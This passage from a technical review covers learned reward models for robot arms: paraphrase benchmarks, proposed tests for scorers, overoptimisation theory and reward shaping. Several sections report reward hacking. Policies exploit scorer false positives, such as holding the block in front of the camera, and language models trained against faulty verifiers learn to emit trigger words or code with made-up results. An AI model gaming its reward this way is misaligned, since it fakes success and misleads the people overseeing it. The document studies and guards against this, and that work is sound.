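Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, built the largest of these tests. Their benchmark has 2,390 recordings of real robots with labelled progress and 21,673 verified paraphrases, about nine per recording. The paraphrases change the words, the sentence structure or the way the instruction expresses the action and its goal. For the arm, the paraphrases might be "place the block inside the bowl", "in the bowl, put the block" and "the block should end up in the bowl".

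Rewording the task alone could change the predicted progress substantially, and could even change the judgment of the same video from failure to success. The problem was widespread and severe in both proprietary and open general-purpose models, and it worsened as the paraphrases moved further from the original. Neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. Reward models trained specifically on robot recordings were much more stable.

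That seems like a good reason to prefer the dedicated models, but their scores may change little under rewording partly because they hardly depend on the instruction. Robometer's results with the drawers suggest this is a real possibility, and a paraphrase test alone cannot rule it out.

Results from *GridWM-Judge*, a benchmark built on six Minigrid environments, are consistent with those of Jeung and colleagues. Vision-language models changed their success-or-failure verdicts in response to harmless differences in wording, the order of the evidence and how the scene was drawn. The paper suggests that the models often fail to track how actions change the state. Reward models for text have the same weakness. In *reWordBench* (2025), small edits that preserved the meaning sometimes pushed accuracy below random guessing. Training the models to give paraphrases similar scores made them more robust,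 including to other kinds of edits.

When an arm is trained on one fixed instruction, the wording adds no noise to the reward. But by choosing a wording, the developer also chooses a reward function, usually without knowing it. A constant offset between the scores from two wordings does no harm, but if the wordings rank episodes differently, at least one of them will train the arm on a wrong ordering. When a robot learns many tasks from varied instructions, the same behaviour can also earn different rewards in different episodes.

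### A test for the arm and the bowl

The tests below start from successful episodes and use the training code's own threshold for success.

| Change | Altered input | Correct score | An episode passes if the score is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Put the block in the bowl" | High | Above the threshold |
| Negation | "Do not put the block in the bowl" | Falls | Below the threshold |
| Object swap | "Put the sponge in the bowl", with a sponge on the table | Falls | Below the threshold |
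| Reversal | The video runs backwards | Falls | Below the threshold, and lower at the end than at the start |
| Truncation | The video stops before the gripper opens | Falls | Below the threshold, though partial credit is fine |
| Reordering | "Push the bowl to the wall, then put the block in it", after the arm did the reverse | Falls | Below the threshold |
| Other instruction | "Open the drawer" | Falls | Below the threshold |
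| Paraphrase | "Place the block inside the bowl" | Stays the same | Still above the threshold |

A reasonable rule is that the scorer passes a row if at least 95% of episodes pass. By the 3/n bound from the previous section, 60 episodes without a miss are enough to show this with 95% confidence. The episodes have to be different, because paraphrases of one video are not independent tests.

If the training code uses the raw score without a threshold, the tester can compare each change in score with the usual gap between successes and failures. If successes average 0.8 and failures 0.2, the gap is 0.6. The score should fall by at least half the gap (0.3) in the rows where it should fall, and a paraphrase should move it by no more than a tenth of the gap (0.06). Truncation needs a looser limit, because an arm that has carried the block to the bowl should still receive most of the progress score.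 These cut-offs are arbitrary, so it is best to fix them before looking at the results.

A person should also read the altered pairs, since an instruction like "Put the sponge in the bowl" is a poor test if a sponge was already in the bowl. The paraphrase row needs a second run on failed episodes, because a rewording that raises a failed episode's score above the threshold creates a false positive that won't show up in successful episodes.

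The rows should stay separate in the results. A scorer that fails on negation can probably still be used to train an arm that will only ever get one instruction, but a scorer that fails on truncation cannot, because a partly trained arm will produce half-finished attempts.

### Behaviour that the tests leave out

A scorer can pass every test in this table and still reward the wrong behaviour. For example, it might interpret every instruction correctly but count the block as inside the bowl whenever the block's outline falls within the bowl's outline in the image. It would pass all seven tests on ordinary recordings, but it would also give full marks to an arm that holds the block between the camera and the bowl. The tests miss this error because they start from recordings of what the arm has already done, and reversing a video or editing its instruction won't produce that image.

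Published results show similar gaps. *TOPReward* matched videos to instructions much better than Robometer did, but was much worse at ranking successes above failures in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. Huang and colleagues found that agents in Montezuma's Revenge earned rewards even for falling off cliffs, which none of the study's altered pairs would have revealed. Luo and colleagues note that fine-tuning a robot's policy creates new behaviour, so even a thorough test of the starting policy's episodes will not cover everything the trained policy does.

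## Why optimisation finds the scorer's errors

Training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, even if the recorded episodes hardly contain it. Suppose the arm has 1,000 possible behaviours, all equally common in the recordings, and the scorer is exactly right about 999 of them. The last one is holding the block in front of the camera, which never succeeds but gets a full score of 1. The scorer's average error on the recordings is only 0.001, so it would look very accurate in a test that measures average error. But a policy that always holds the block in front of the camera gets a perfect score and a grounded return of 0.

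The error grows because the policy changes how often each behaviour occurs. If D(b) is the share of behaviour b in the recordings, π(b) its share under the policy and e(b) the scorer's error on it, then

average error under the policy = Σ D(b) × [π(b)/D(b)] × |e(b)|

The ratio in brackets rises from 1 to 1,000 for the faulty behaviour, so the average error rises from 0.001 to 1. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a similar bound for language models trained on human preferences. The bound multiplies the reward model's error on its training data by a coefficient for how far the policy has moved from that data. It applies only if the data give some probability to everything the policy does. If nobody recorded the arm blocking the camera, the ratio is infinite and the bound puts no limit on the error.

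Training may not go all the way to the faulty behaviour. Let 99 of the 1,000 behaviours succeed 80% of the time, with a correct average score of 0.8, while the other 900 always fail and score 0. The policy starts by choosing among all 1,000 at random. Developers often hold a policy near its starting point, or near some other reference policy, by subtracting a penalty from the score. The usual penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The best policy under this penalised objective is

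π(b) ∝ π_ref(b) × exp(score(b)/λ)

A smaller λ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

| λ | Average score | Grounded return | Share of the faulty behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 36% |
| 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 89% |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 99.6% |

The score rises all the way down the table, while the grounded return rises to 0.74 and then falls to zero. Moderate optimisation mostly selects the 99 good behaviours because there are so many of them, but strong optimisation selects the one behaviour with the highest score.

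### What a low average error guarantees

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch: the reward model has a low error on its data, but the policy trained on it has a high regret. Regret is the share of the achievable return that the policy misses:

regret = (best return − policy's return) / (best return − worst return)

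They ask which data distributions rule out a mismatch. They call a distribution D over state-action pairs safe, for an error level ε and a regret level L, if every policy that is optimal for a reward model with expected error at most ε under D has regret below L. The error is measured as a fraction of the true reward's range.

The good news is that if D gives every state-action pair some probability, then for any L above zero there is an ε small enough to make D safe. The bad news is how small. A summary that Lukas Fluri wrote for the forum LessWrong gives a sufficient condition:

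ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × min D(s, a) × L

This is within a factor of √2 of the best possible bound. The condition is hard to meet because it depends on min D(s, a), the probability of the rarest state-action pair. For a single state with 1,000 equally common actions, the permitted error is about 0.0007 × L, so the toy scorer's error of 0.001 is too high. A real arm has so many combinations of camera image and motor command that the rarest has practically zero probability, and the permitted error shrinks with it.

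In practice a tester fixes the acceptable error ε first, say at 1%, and the guarantee then fails for many realistic distributions. It fails whenever some policy has a regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits have a combined probability below ε in the data. The proof constructs a reward model that gives very high rewards on those pairs and is correct everywhere else. The average error stays small because the pairs are rare in the data, but the best policy under this model is the one with high regret.

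Better data cannot always fix this. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two share a state-action pair, no data distribution is safe, because its probabilities add up to 1 and the state-action pairs of at least one bad policy must get no more than ε in total. At an error level of 1%, a hundred such policies are enough. A robot arm could plausibly have that many, although they would all have to differ from the first command onwards.

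These are worst-case results. A single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely anyone is to end up with that model, and the results assume a policy that is fully optimal for it. Fluri points out that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how many observed failures the theorems explain. The theorems don't show that any particular scorer will fail, but they do show that a low average error on recordings cannot certify a scorer, even with unlimited recordings of the same kind.

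### What a reference policy changes

Penalising distance from a reference policy weakens both results. With full coverage and a small enough error, Fluri and colleagues prove only that the trained policy beats the reference policy, provided the reference was not already the best policy under the true reward with the penalty. If the reference policy puts the block in the bowl 5% of the time, the trained policy is guaranteed only to succeed more than 5% of the time.

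The negative result still holds too, although the bad policy must now have even lower probability under the data. For training on human preferences with a KL penalty, the data are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. Language models can give a vast number of answers, so this condition is easy to meet.

A scorer whose output stays between 0 and 1 limits the damage somewhat. Under the penalised formula above, no behaviour's share can grow by more than a factor of exp(1/λ). At λ = 0.2 that factor is about 148, so a faulty behaviour that starts at one in 1,000 can never exceed 15%. The same limit applies to correct behaviour, so if the reference policy succeeds in one episode in 1,000, the trained policy cannot succeed in more than 15%. Because an untrained arm rarely succeeds, a penalty strong enough to exclude rare errors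 also excludes its successes.

### Why the grounded return rises first

The pattern in the table is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation.

A policy's occupancy measure lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each entry by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's return. If the numbers of states and actions are finite, the occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A reward function is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy as far as possible in that direction. Two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly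 when the angle between their directions is zero, after removing the components that no policy can affect.

A two-dimensional example shows what happens at a face. Let x be the points the arm earns for having the block in the bowl, and y the points for holding it in front of the camera. The grounded return is x, but the scorer does not distinguish the two and gives x + y. The angle between the reward directions, (1, 0) and (1, 1), is 45°. A point of x takes two units of time, a point of y takes one, and the arm has three units, so 2x + y ≤ 3.

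An untrained arm wastes most of its time, so at first it can increase both x and y. The score rises fastest when they increase equally, which takes the arm to x = 1, y = 1, where the score is 2 and the grounded return is 1. The arm is now using all its time, so it can raise the score further only by giving up some x for twice as much y. Training continues this trade until x = 0, y = 3, where the score is 3 and the grounded return is 0.

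If training starts inside the polytope and the angle between the true reward and the training reward is below 90°, the true reward always rises until training reaches a face. Training then moves along the faces, and each new face changes its direction and could make the true reward fall. A fall is more likely when the angle is large.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for such falls in small simulated problems, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They mixed the true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions, optimised the mixture with increasing strength, and measured the true reward at each point. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases, across 30,400 data points, so the effect doesn't require a contrived reward. The 19.3% isn't an estimate of how often a robot's scorer will fail, because it depends on how they mixed the rewards, and a vision-language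 model's errors are not random mixtures.

They also derived a rule for stopping training in time, which is to stop once the gain in score per unit of distance the occupancy measure moves falls below sin(θ) times the length of the scorer's reward vector. Here θ is an upper limit on the angle between the scorer's reward and the true one. In the example, the gain per unit of distance is 1.41 on the first stretch and 0.45 along the edge. With the correct θ of 45°, the threshold is 1, so training stops at the corner between them with a grounded return of 1. With a θ of 15°, which is too small, the threshold would be 0.37 and training would continue until the return was 0.

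The rule prevented the fall in all their experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the kind and size of the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. In the example it gives up a third, since the arm could have reached 1.5 by spending all its time on x. For a real arm, nobody knows θ in advance, and occupancy measures over camera images are hard to estimate. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from an expensive but trustworthy evaluation, such as expert judgement.

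How bad the outcome gets also depends on the scorer's largest errors and the optimiser's capability. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result that treats the proxy as the true goal plus an error. If very large errors are more common than very large true values, selecting ever higher scores eventually becomes useless or even lowers the true value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an imperfect proxy can still improve on existing performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

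### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

The toy scorer's only error was a false positive. A false negative on one behaviour in 1,000 would have done almost no harm, because the policy could have used any of the other good behaviours. Huang and colleagues argue that false positives generally do more harm than false negatives.

They treat the score as a heuristic h(s), a guess at V*(s), the best return still obtainable from state s. If the scorer credits the arm with a grasp that never happened, the guess is too high, because the arm still has to go back and grasp the block. They then use a 2021 result by Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, which splits the gap between the best policy and the trained one into two parts:

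V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = regret + bias

In this formula, regret is how far the policy falls short on the altered problem, where the heuristic h supplies extra reward. Bias comes from solving the altered problem instead of the real one, and its upper bound has two terms. The first sums V* − h along the best policy's path, so it grows when h is too low. The second sums h minus the altered problem's best value along the trained policy's path, so it grows when h is too high.

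A heuristic h is pessimistic if h(s) never exceeds the best available action's immediate reward plus the discounted h of the next state. The second term of the bias then cannot be positive, so the first term alone bounds the bias. A single overestimate breaks this condition. The policy may then seek out overrated states and encounter more overestimates, and the second term no longer has a simple bound.

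That feedback is a real danger, but the argument doesn't prove that false positives slow learning more, because it compares upper bounds, and a higher bound on the gap doesn't mean a larger gap. False negatives also raise the bound, through the first term. A scorer that always outputs 0 is perfectly pessimistic when no true reward is negative, yet the arm learns nothing from it. Most importantly, Huang and colleagues analyse only the bias and leave the regret part to the learning algorithm, but false negatives do their harm through regret, by depriving the learner of rewards.

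The experiment used the first three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. Simulated scorers read the player's position from the game engine, so the researchers controlled every error. The agent learned with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and in most cases also received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. One faulty scorer gave small rewards anywhere within a set distance of the correct position. The other rewarded later instructions even if the player had skipped the earlier ones.

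| Agent | Reached the exit | Area under the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0% | All runs failed |
| PPO + perfect scorer | 100% | 0.287 |
| PPO + bonus | 100% | 0.550 |
| PPO + bonus + perfect scorer | 100% | 0.608 |
| PPO + bonus + rewards near the target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| PPO + bonus + rewards in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

False positives hurt an agent that would have succeeded without a scorer. When it could earn the rewards in any order, the agent kept walking towards the final door without the key. Completing every step would still have earned the maximum total, but most runs never did.

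The comparison with false negatives is weaker. Huang and colleagues count PPO with the bonus as the case in which every reward is a false negative, since it has no scorer. But PPO alone has no scorer either, and it never reached the exit, so missing every reward was harmless only when the bonus guided the player. In a second experiment, they removed the reward from x% of the rewarded states or added a small one-off reward at x% of the locations on the map, and the removals did less harm. But a map has far more locations than subgoals, so the same x produces many more false positives than false negatives. They acknowledge that their tasks, in which true rewards are extremely rare, may overstate the harm from false positives.

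### Errors the policy can learn to cause

Random errors give little reason to expect an asymmetry. If a verifier passes failures at a rate ρ₊ and rejects successes at a rate ρ₋, whatever the behaviour, then

average score = ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) × success rate

The first term is a constant offset. The factor in brackets, J, shrinks the difference between good and bad behaviour, and both kinds of error reduce J equally. The verifier from the earlier precision table, with ρ₊ = 0.05 and ρ₋ = 0.10, keeps 85% of the difference.

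Two verifiers with the same J can still differ in how noisy their scores are. Suppose one verifier has a false positive rate ρ₊ of 0.6 and a false negative rate ρ₋ of 0.1, and another has the rates swapped, so that J is 0.3 for both. When nearly every episode fails, the variance of the score is about ρ₊(1 − ρ₊), which is 0.24 for the first verifier and 0.09 for the second. Detecting the same improvement therefore takes about 2.7 times as many episodes with the first verifier. When nearly every episode succeeds, the second verifier is noisier. Random false positives are therefore more harmful early in training, when most episodes fail, and random false negatives are more harmful late in training, when most succeed.

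Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors in language-model training. In the one direct comparison they report at J = 0.3, on code generation, performance was 16.0 with mostly false negatives, 14.6 with mostly false positives and 20.8 with correct rewards, so the kind of error mattered much less than having so many errors. Repairing false negatives from real answer checkers raised final performance from 51.82 to 54.46. They conclude that an error's rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to cause it.

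Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by training language models on arithmetic with specific faults built into a correct verifier, while tracking true accuracy. One fault made the verifier reject every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. The models found ways around it, one by answering in Chinese, and the fault only delayed training. False positives had more lasting effects. When the verifier passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code with made-up results, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the correct verifier.

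Two properties of the trigger explained most of the difference: how often the model produced it before training, and whether outputs containing it were better or worse than average. Common triggers led to collapse when they appeared with wrong answers and to a plateau when they appeared with right ones. Rare triggers that appeared with wrong answers tended to disappear as the model learned the real task. This qualifies the toy case, which assumes that training finds the best-scoring behaviour however rare it is. An arm that hardly ever blocks the camera by accident may learn to use the bowl first and never discover the fault.

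A lower false-positive rate was not always safer. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one. Accepting errors in only one direction halved the accepted range but made the final result worse, apparently because it pushed the model towards consistently over- or underestimating.

Some false positives do little harm because the policy cannot learn to produce them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), faulty unit tests raised a code-writing model's training reward by 8.37 points, and close to half of the falsely rewarded programs were definitely wrong. The model did not learn to seek these rewards, and Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on separate tests was unaffected. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), true reward peaked at 0.704 in training with a less precise verifier and at 0.871 with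 a more precise one. Because each result came from a single run, the paper does not conclude that false positives are inherently worse than false negatives.

These experiments all used language models writing text. The mechanism should carry over to a robot arm, although an arm cannot trigger an error just by inserting a word. If the scorer misses successes when the block enters the bowl from the left, the arm can learn to approach from the right. If the scorer never recognises success with a glass bowl, the arm cannot avoid the error and learns nothing about glass bowls. If it gives full marks for a block lying just behind the bowl, where half-trained arms often drop it, the arm earns no more reward by improving further. A false positive that the policy can easily reproduce is usually worse than a false negative it can avoid, but a false negative it cannot avoid can stop learning altogether.

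### A case in which the true reward kept rising

The main evidence against expecting true reward to fall as the score rises comes from Baumli and colleagues, whose agents' true reward kept rising with the score until training ended. Enlarging the CLIP model that supplied the rewards from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters improved its precision and recall on recorded episodes, and the agents trained on it earned more true reward. In that setting, a test on recordings did predict how useful a scorer would be in training.

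The setting was favourable because the threshold excluded uncertain cases and the episode ended as soon as the agent received a reward. The agent therefore could not collect the same false positive at every step. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with learned scorers, by contrast, similarity scores accumulated over steps, and the scorer moved on to the next instruction once the total reached a cap. False positives there could reward the agent and make it skip part of the task.

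It was also hard to appear to succeed at the tasks without actually succeeding. Some involved opening apps on a simulated Android phone, where the screen usually shows whether the right app is open. The others involved finding, lifting and placing objects in a simulated house. The goals came from a fixed list of achievable ones. None of the tasks tested contact forces or a slipping grasp on a physical arm.

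The training budget is the most important limit. If the true reward is still rising when training ends, the scorer's errors may be harmless, or the policy may not have found them yet. The two cases look the same down to λ = 0.1 in the table at the start of this section. Training longer against the same frozen scorer, with the true reward logged throughout, would help tell them apart.

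## Turning a score into a per-step reward

The learning algorithm needs a reward at every step, and a developer can compute that reward from the score in several ways. Some of these formulas give the arm more total reward for stopping just short of the goal than for reaching it, so the arm can learn the wrong behaviour even if the score measures progress perfectly.

### Four formulas

Let Φ(s) be the scorer's estimate of progress in state s, from 0 to 1, and let an action take the arm from s to s'. Four rewards are common:

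- The level reward is Φ(s'), the progress in the new state.
- The difference reward is Φ(s') − Φ(s), the progress gained or lost in that step.
- The potential-based reward is R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where R is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. A number attached to each state and used in this way is a potential.
- The success-only reward is R alone.

The second and third look almost the same, but they add up differently over an episode. In an episode of three steps through states with potentials Φ₀ to Φ₃, the difference rewards sum to

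(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(Φ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(Φ₃ − Φ₂) = −Φ₀ + (1 − γ)Φ₁ + γ(1 − γ)Φ₂ + γ²Φ₃

A small share of each intermediate potential remains. The extra γ in the potential-based reward removes it:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The same algebra gives the totals for an episode of N steps.

| Reward | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| Level | Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N) |
| Difference | (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᴺ⁻²Φ(s_N₋₁)] + γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) |
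| Potential-based | Success-only total + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) |
| Success-only | γᴺ⁻¹ if step N succeeds, otherwise 0 |

### Holding the block over the bowl

Suppose the gripper holds the block over the bowl and the scorer correctly reports Φ = 0.9. If the arm lets go, the block lands in the bowl with probability p (Φ = 1). Otherwise it bounces off the table and stays out of reach permanently (Φ = 0.3). The arm can also hold the block indefinitely. The episode has no time limit and continues after a drop, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the goal is to get the block into the bowl, letting go is better for any p > 0, because holding on never succeeds.

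| Reward | Hold forever | Block lands in bowl | Block lost | Letting go is better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, success ends the episode | 90 | 1 | 30 | Never |
| Level, episode continues after success | 90 | 100 | 30 | p > 6/7 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.1 | −0.6 | p > 6/7 |
| Potential-based, potential 0 at the end | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | p > 0 |
| Success-only | 0 | 1 | 0 | p > 0 |

Under the level reward, hovering earns 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90. Success earns 1, and then the rewards stop. Even losing the block earns 30, so the arm earns more by failing than by succeeding. This is the constant-offset problem from the first section on a much larger scale.

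Under the difference reward, hovering earns nothing because progress doesn't change. Letting go earns 0.1p − 0.6(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p exceeds 6/7, or about 86%. An arm that succeeds 80% of the time at this step would therefore learn to hold on. If the arm could recover from a drop by picking up the block and getting back to Φ = 0.9 after 50 steps, the threshold would fall to about 70%.

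Under the potential-based reward, each step of hovering gives 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009, for a total of −0.9. A successful release gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because the potential is set to 0 at the end of the episode. A drop gives −0.603 at once and another −0.297 over the remaining steps, also for a total of −0.9. Letting go therefore gives p − 0.9 on average, which is better than hovering for any p above 0. Every entry in this row is the success-only entry minus 0.9, the potential at the start.

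The level reward can still work. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to estimate progress from video and used its estimate, scaled and clipped, as the only reward. They also tested potential-based shaping but found the plain level sufficient. Starting from random behaviour, their robots learned 24 of 40 unfamiliar tasks. The second row of the table suggests that the level reward works only when the episode continues after success and the last step is not too risky. Clipping also needs care, because all states above the clipping point earn the same reward, and hovering could be one of them.

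### Robo-Dopamine's "semantic trap"

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, argue that the difference reward has a flaw they call the semantic trap. They derive the total in the table above and let the number of steps N go to infinity. The last potential, γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N), then shrinks to zero, which leaves

(1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …] − Φ(s₀)

If the reward at each step is the change in the progress score, its discounted total is the level reward's discounted total times 1 − γ, minus a constant. The paper concludes that the robot will reach a state with high progress and stay there instead of completing the task.

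The algebra is correct, but the conclusion needs a further assumption. If the episode continues after success and the score stays at 1, an arm that finishes collects 1 at every step and a hovering arm collects 0.9, so finishing is better if it is certain to work. The trap holds in a continuing episode if finishing is risky, as in the example with p below 6/7, or if the score drops after success. Suppose the arm withdraws after releasing the block, the rim of the bowl hides the block from the camera, and the score settles at 0.85. The arm gains 0.1 and then loses 0.15, so hovering is better even when p is 1.

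Ending the episode on success removes the second problem but not the first. N is then finite, so the last term does not vanish, and the arm keeps its gain of 0.1 whatever the camera shows afterwards. But the last term is worth exactly as much as staying at Φ = 1 forever, so the threshold is still 6/7. Ending on success makes the level reward worse, because the condition that had a threshold of 6/7 can then never be met.

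Tan and colleagues use the potential-based form instead. Without it, average success on three real-robot tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robot stalled in states that were nearly good enough. This is strong evidence that the formula matters, but their full reward adds both the extra γ and a success reward to the plain difference. In the example, adding a success reward of 1 alone lowers the threshold from 6/7 to 6/17, or about 35%, so much of the improvement could come from the success reward.

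Their success reward comes from the same progress model, which triggers it whenever Φ reaches 0.95. Potential-based shaping can correct for errors in Φ but not in the reward R, so it preserves the best policy for making the model output 0.95, which may not be the best policy for putting the block in the bowl. The faulty scorer in the first section gave 0.95 to a block held in front of the camera, so an arm that did this would collect the full reward.

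### What policy invariance requires

The guarantee behind the potential-based form comes from a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out the proof, which is short. Let Q(s, a) be the best return the arm can expect after taking action a in state s. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = average of [R + γ max Q(s', a')]

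where the maximum is over the next action a'. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s') on the right, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

Q − Φ satisfies the same equation under the shaped reward that Q satisfies under R. Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, subtracting it cannot change which action is best. The identity also holds for the value of any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is nearly optimal under R.

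The proof relies on four conditions, and robot code can easily violate any of them.

1. The potential depends only on the state.
2. The discount factor in the shaping term is the same as the one in the return.
3. The arm receives the whole shaping term, including its negative values.
4. The potential is 0 wherever an episode ends.

Dropping the negative values would let the arm accumulate reward without limit by repeatedly raising and lowering the block. It would earn about 0.6 each time it raised the block from Φ = 0.3 to 0.9 and lose nothing when it lowered the block again. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalized for riding away, and learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

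The original theorem covers tasks that never end or that end in a single absorbing state. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to episodes that can end in several places. The total shaped reward then includes γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the arm finishes and can change the best policy. In his example, one final state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With any γ above 10/99, the zero-reward state gets the higher shaped return. Setting the potential to 0 at the end of every episode solves the problem, and a state can still keep its usual potential when an episode passes through it without ending.

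The potential should also be zero when an episode ends at a time limit, unless the critic estimates the value of the last state as though the episode continued. In that case the potential should keep its normal value. Suppose the critic makes no such estimate, ten steps remain, and the code uses the scorer's raw output for the last state. The hovering arm then keeps most of its potential when time runs out, and letting go is better only if p exceeds about 32%.

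In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke the second condition. They had a language model judge an agent's progress in two text environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and converted its judgments into potentials. They used γ in the shaping term but a smaller factor, γρ, when summing the rewards, so the intermediate potentials no longer cancelled. They acknowledge that the result is not policy-invariant. Their method still had a higher success rate in all six comparisons, by 5.08 percentage points on average, than GRPO (a policy-gradient method that compares a group of attempts at the same task) with an outcome-only reward.

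Dropping the guarantee can therefore be worthwhile when the score is good and the steps are safe. But for the arm over the bowl, ρ = 0.9 would raise the threshold for letting go from 0 to about 75%, because the smaller factor hides most of what the arm loses by waiting.

### Scores that depend on more than the state

Few video scorers meet the first condition. Schroeder and colleagues' model receives the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous estimate. Tan and colleagues average three estimates, one of which builds on the previous step's estimate. The same arrangement of arm, block and bowl can therefore get different scores in different episodes.

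Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, give a more general condition that covers such scores. Write Φ_t for the potential at step t, whatever it depends on. The best policy stays the same if the expected value of

γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t

does not depend on the action at step t. A score computed only from past frames satisfies this if the final potential is 0, because the score is already fixed when the arm acts. Dependence on the past is then harmless in principle, although a critic that sees only the current image cannot predict such a score exactly and will learn from noisier targets.

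The code must use the same score for a state both times it appears, first as Φ(s') and then as Φ(s). Suppose it scores the hovering arm 0.90 at the end of one clip and 0.88 at the start of the next. Each step of hovering then earns 0.99 × 0.90 − 0.88 = +0.011, or 1.1 in total, while a successful release earns 0.12. An inconsistency of 0.02 therefore makes hovering better than certain success. Computing each score once and storing it prevents this.

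The guarantee fails completely when the score depends on the future. The shuffling method of Ma and colleagues needs the finished video, so the score for the moment above the bowl can change with what the arm does next. The subtracted Φ_t then differs between actions and no longer cancels when they are compared. A scorer whose input includes the motor command causes the same problem. Forbes and colleagues explain in their review of earlier work that, when potentials depend on the action, the learner has to add the potential back when it chooses what to do.

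Retraining the scorer on the policy's latest episodes can also make the score depend on the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that potentials can change over time without changing the best policy. Its method recomputes the shaped rewards of all stored experience after each update of the potential. Otherwise, the learner would mix rewards shaped by different potentials, and the shaping terms wouldn't cancel.

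Forbes and colleagues offer a way to convert a score that is already used as a plain per-step reward. The arm receives the reward as usual until the last step, when the sum of all earlier rewards is subtracted, adjusted for discounting. This works for any reward that doesn't depend on future actions, and in two small grid environments it kept agents from settling on a poor policy. However, the final subtraction can be very large. An arm that hovers at a constant reward of 0.9 through a 200-step episode would receive a final reward of about −575, because a penalty discounted that heavily has to be large to cancel the earlier rewards. Forbes and colleagues warn that an agent may at first learn to treat late states as bad in general, and they propose subtracting the average reward at each step to reduce this effect.

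### What a wrong potential costs

Policy invariance guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that the arm will find it quickly. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several algorithms, shaping with a potential has the same effect as adding the potential to the learner's initial Q estimates. The potential is therefore a first guess of each state's value. If the guess is wrong, the arm has to correct it by trial and error, which may take more robot time than the project has.

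The ideal guess is the best return obtainable from each state, and task progress can be far from it. If p = 0.5, the block held over the bowl is worth 0.5 and the lost block 0. With these values as potentials, letting go earns 0 on average and hovering earns −0.005, so the better action earns more from the first step. With the progress scores of 0.9 and 0.3 instead, letting go earns about −0.25 on average in the first step and hovering −0.009. The arm will favor hovering until its critic learns that those small losses continue indefinitely. Both potentials lead to the same best policy, but a short training run with the progress scores could easily end with the arm still hovering.

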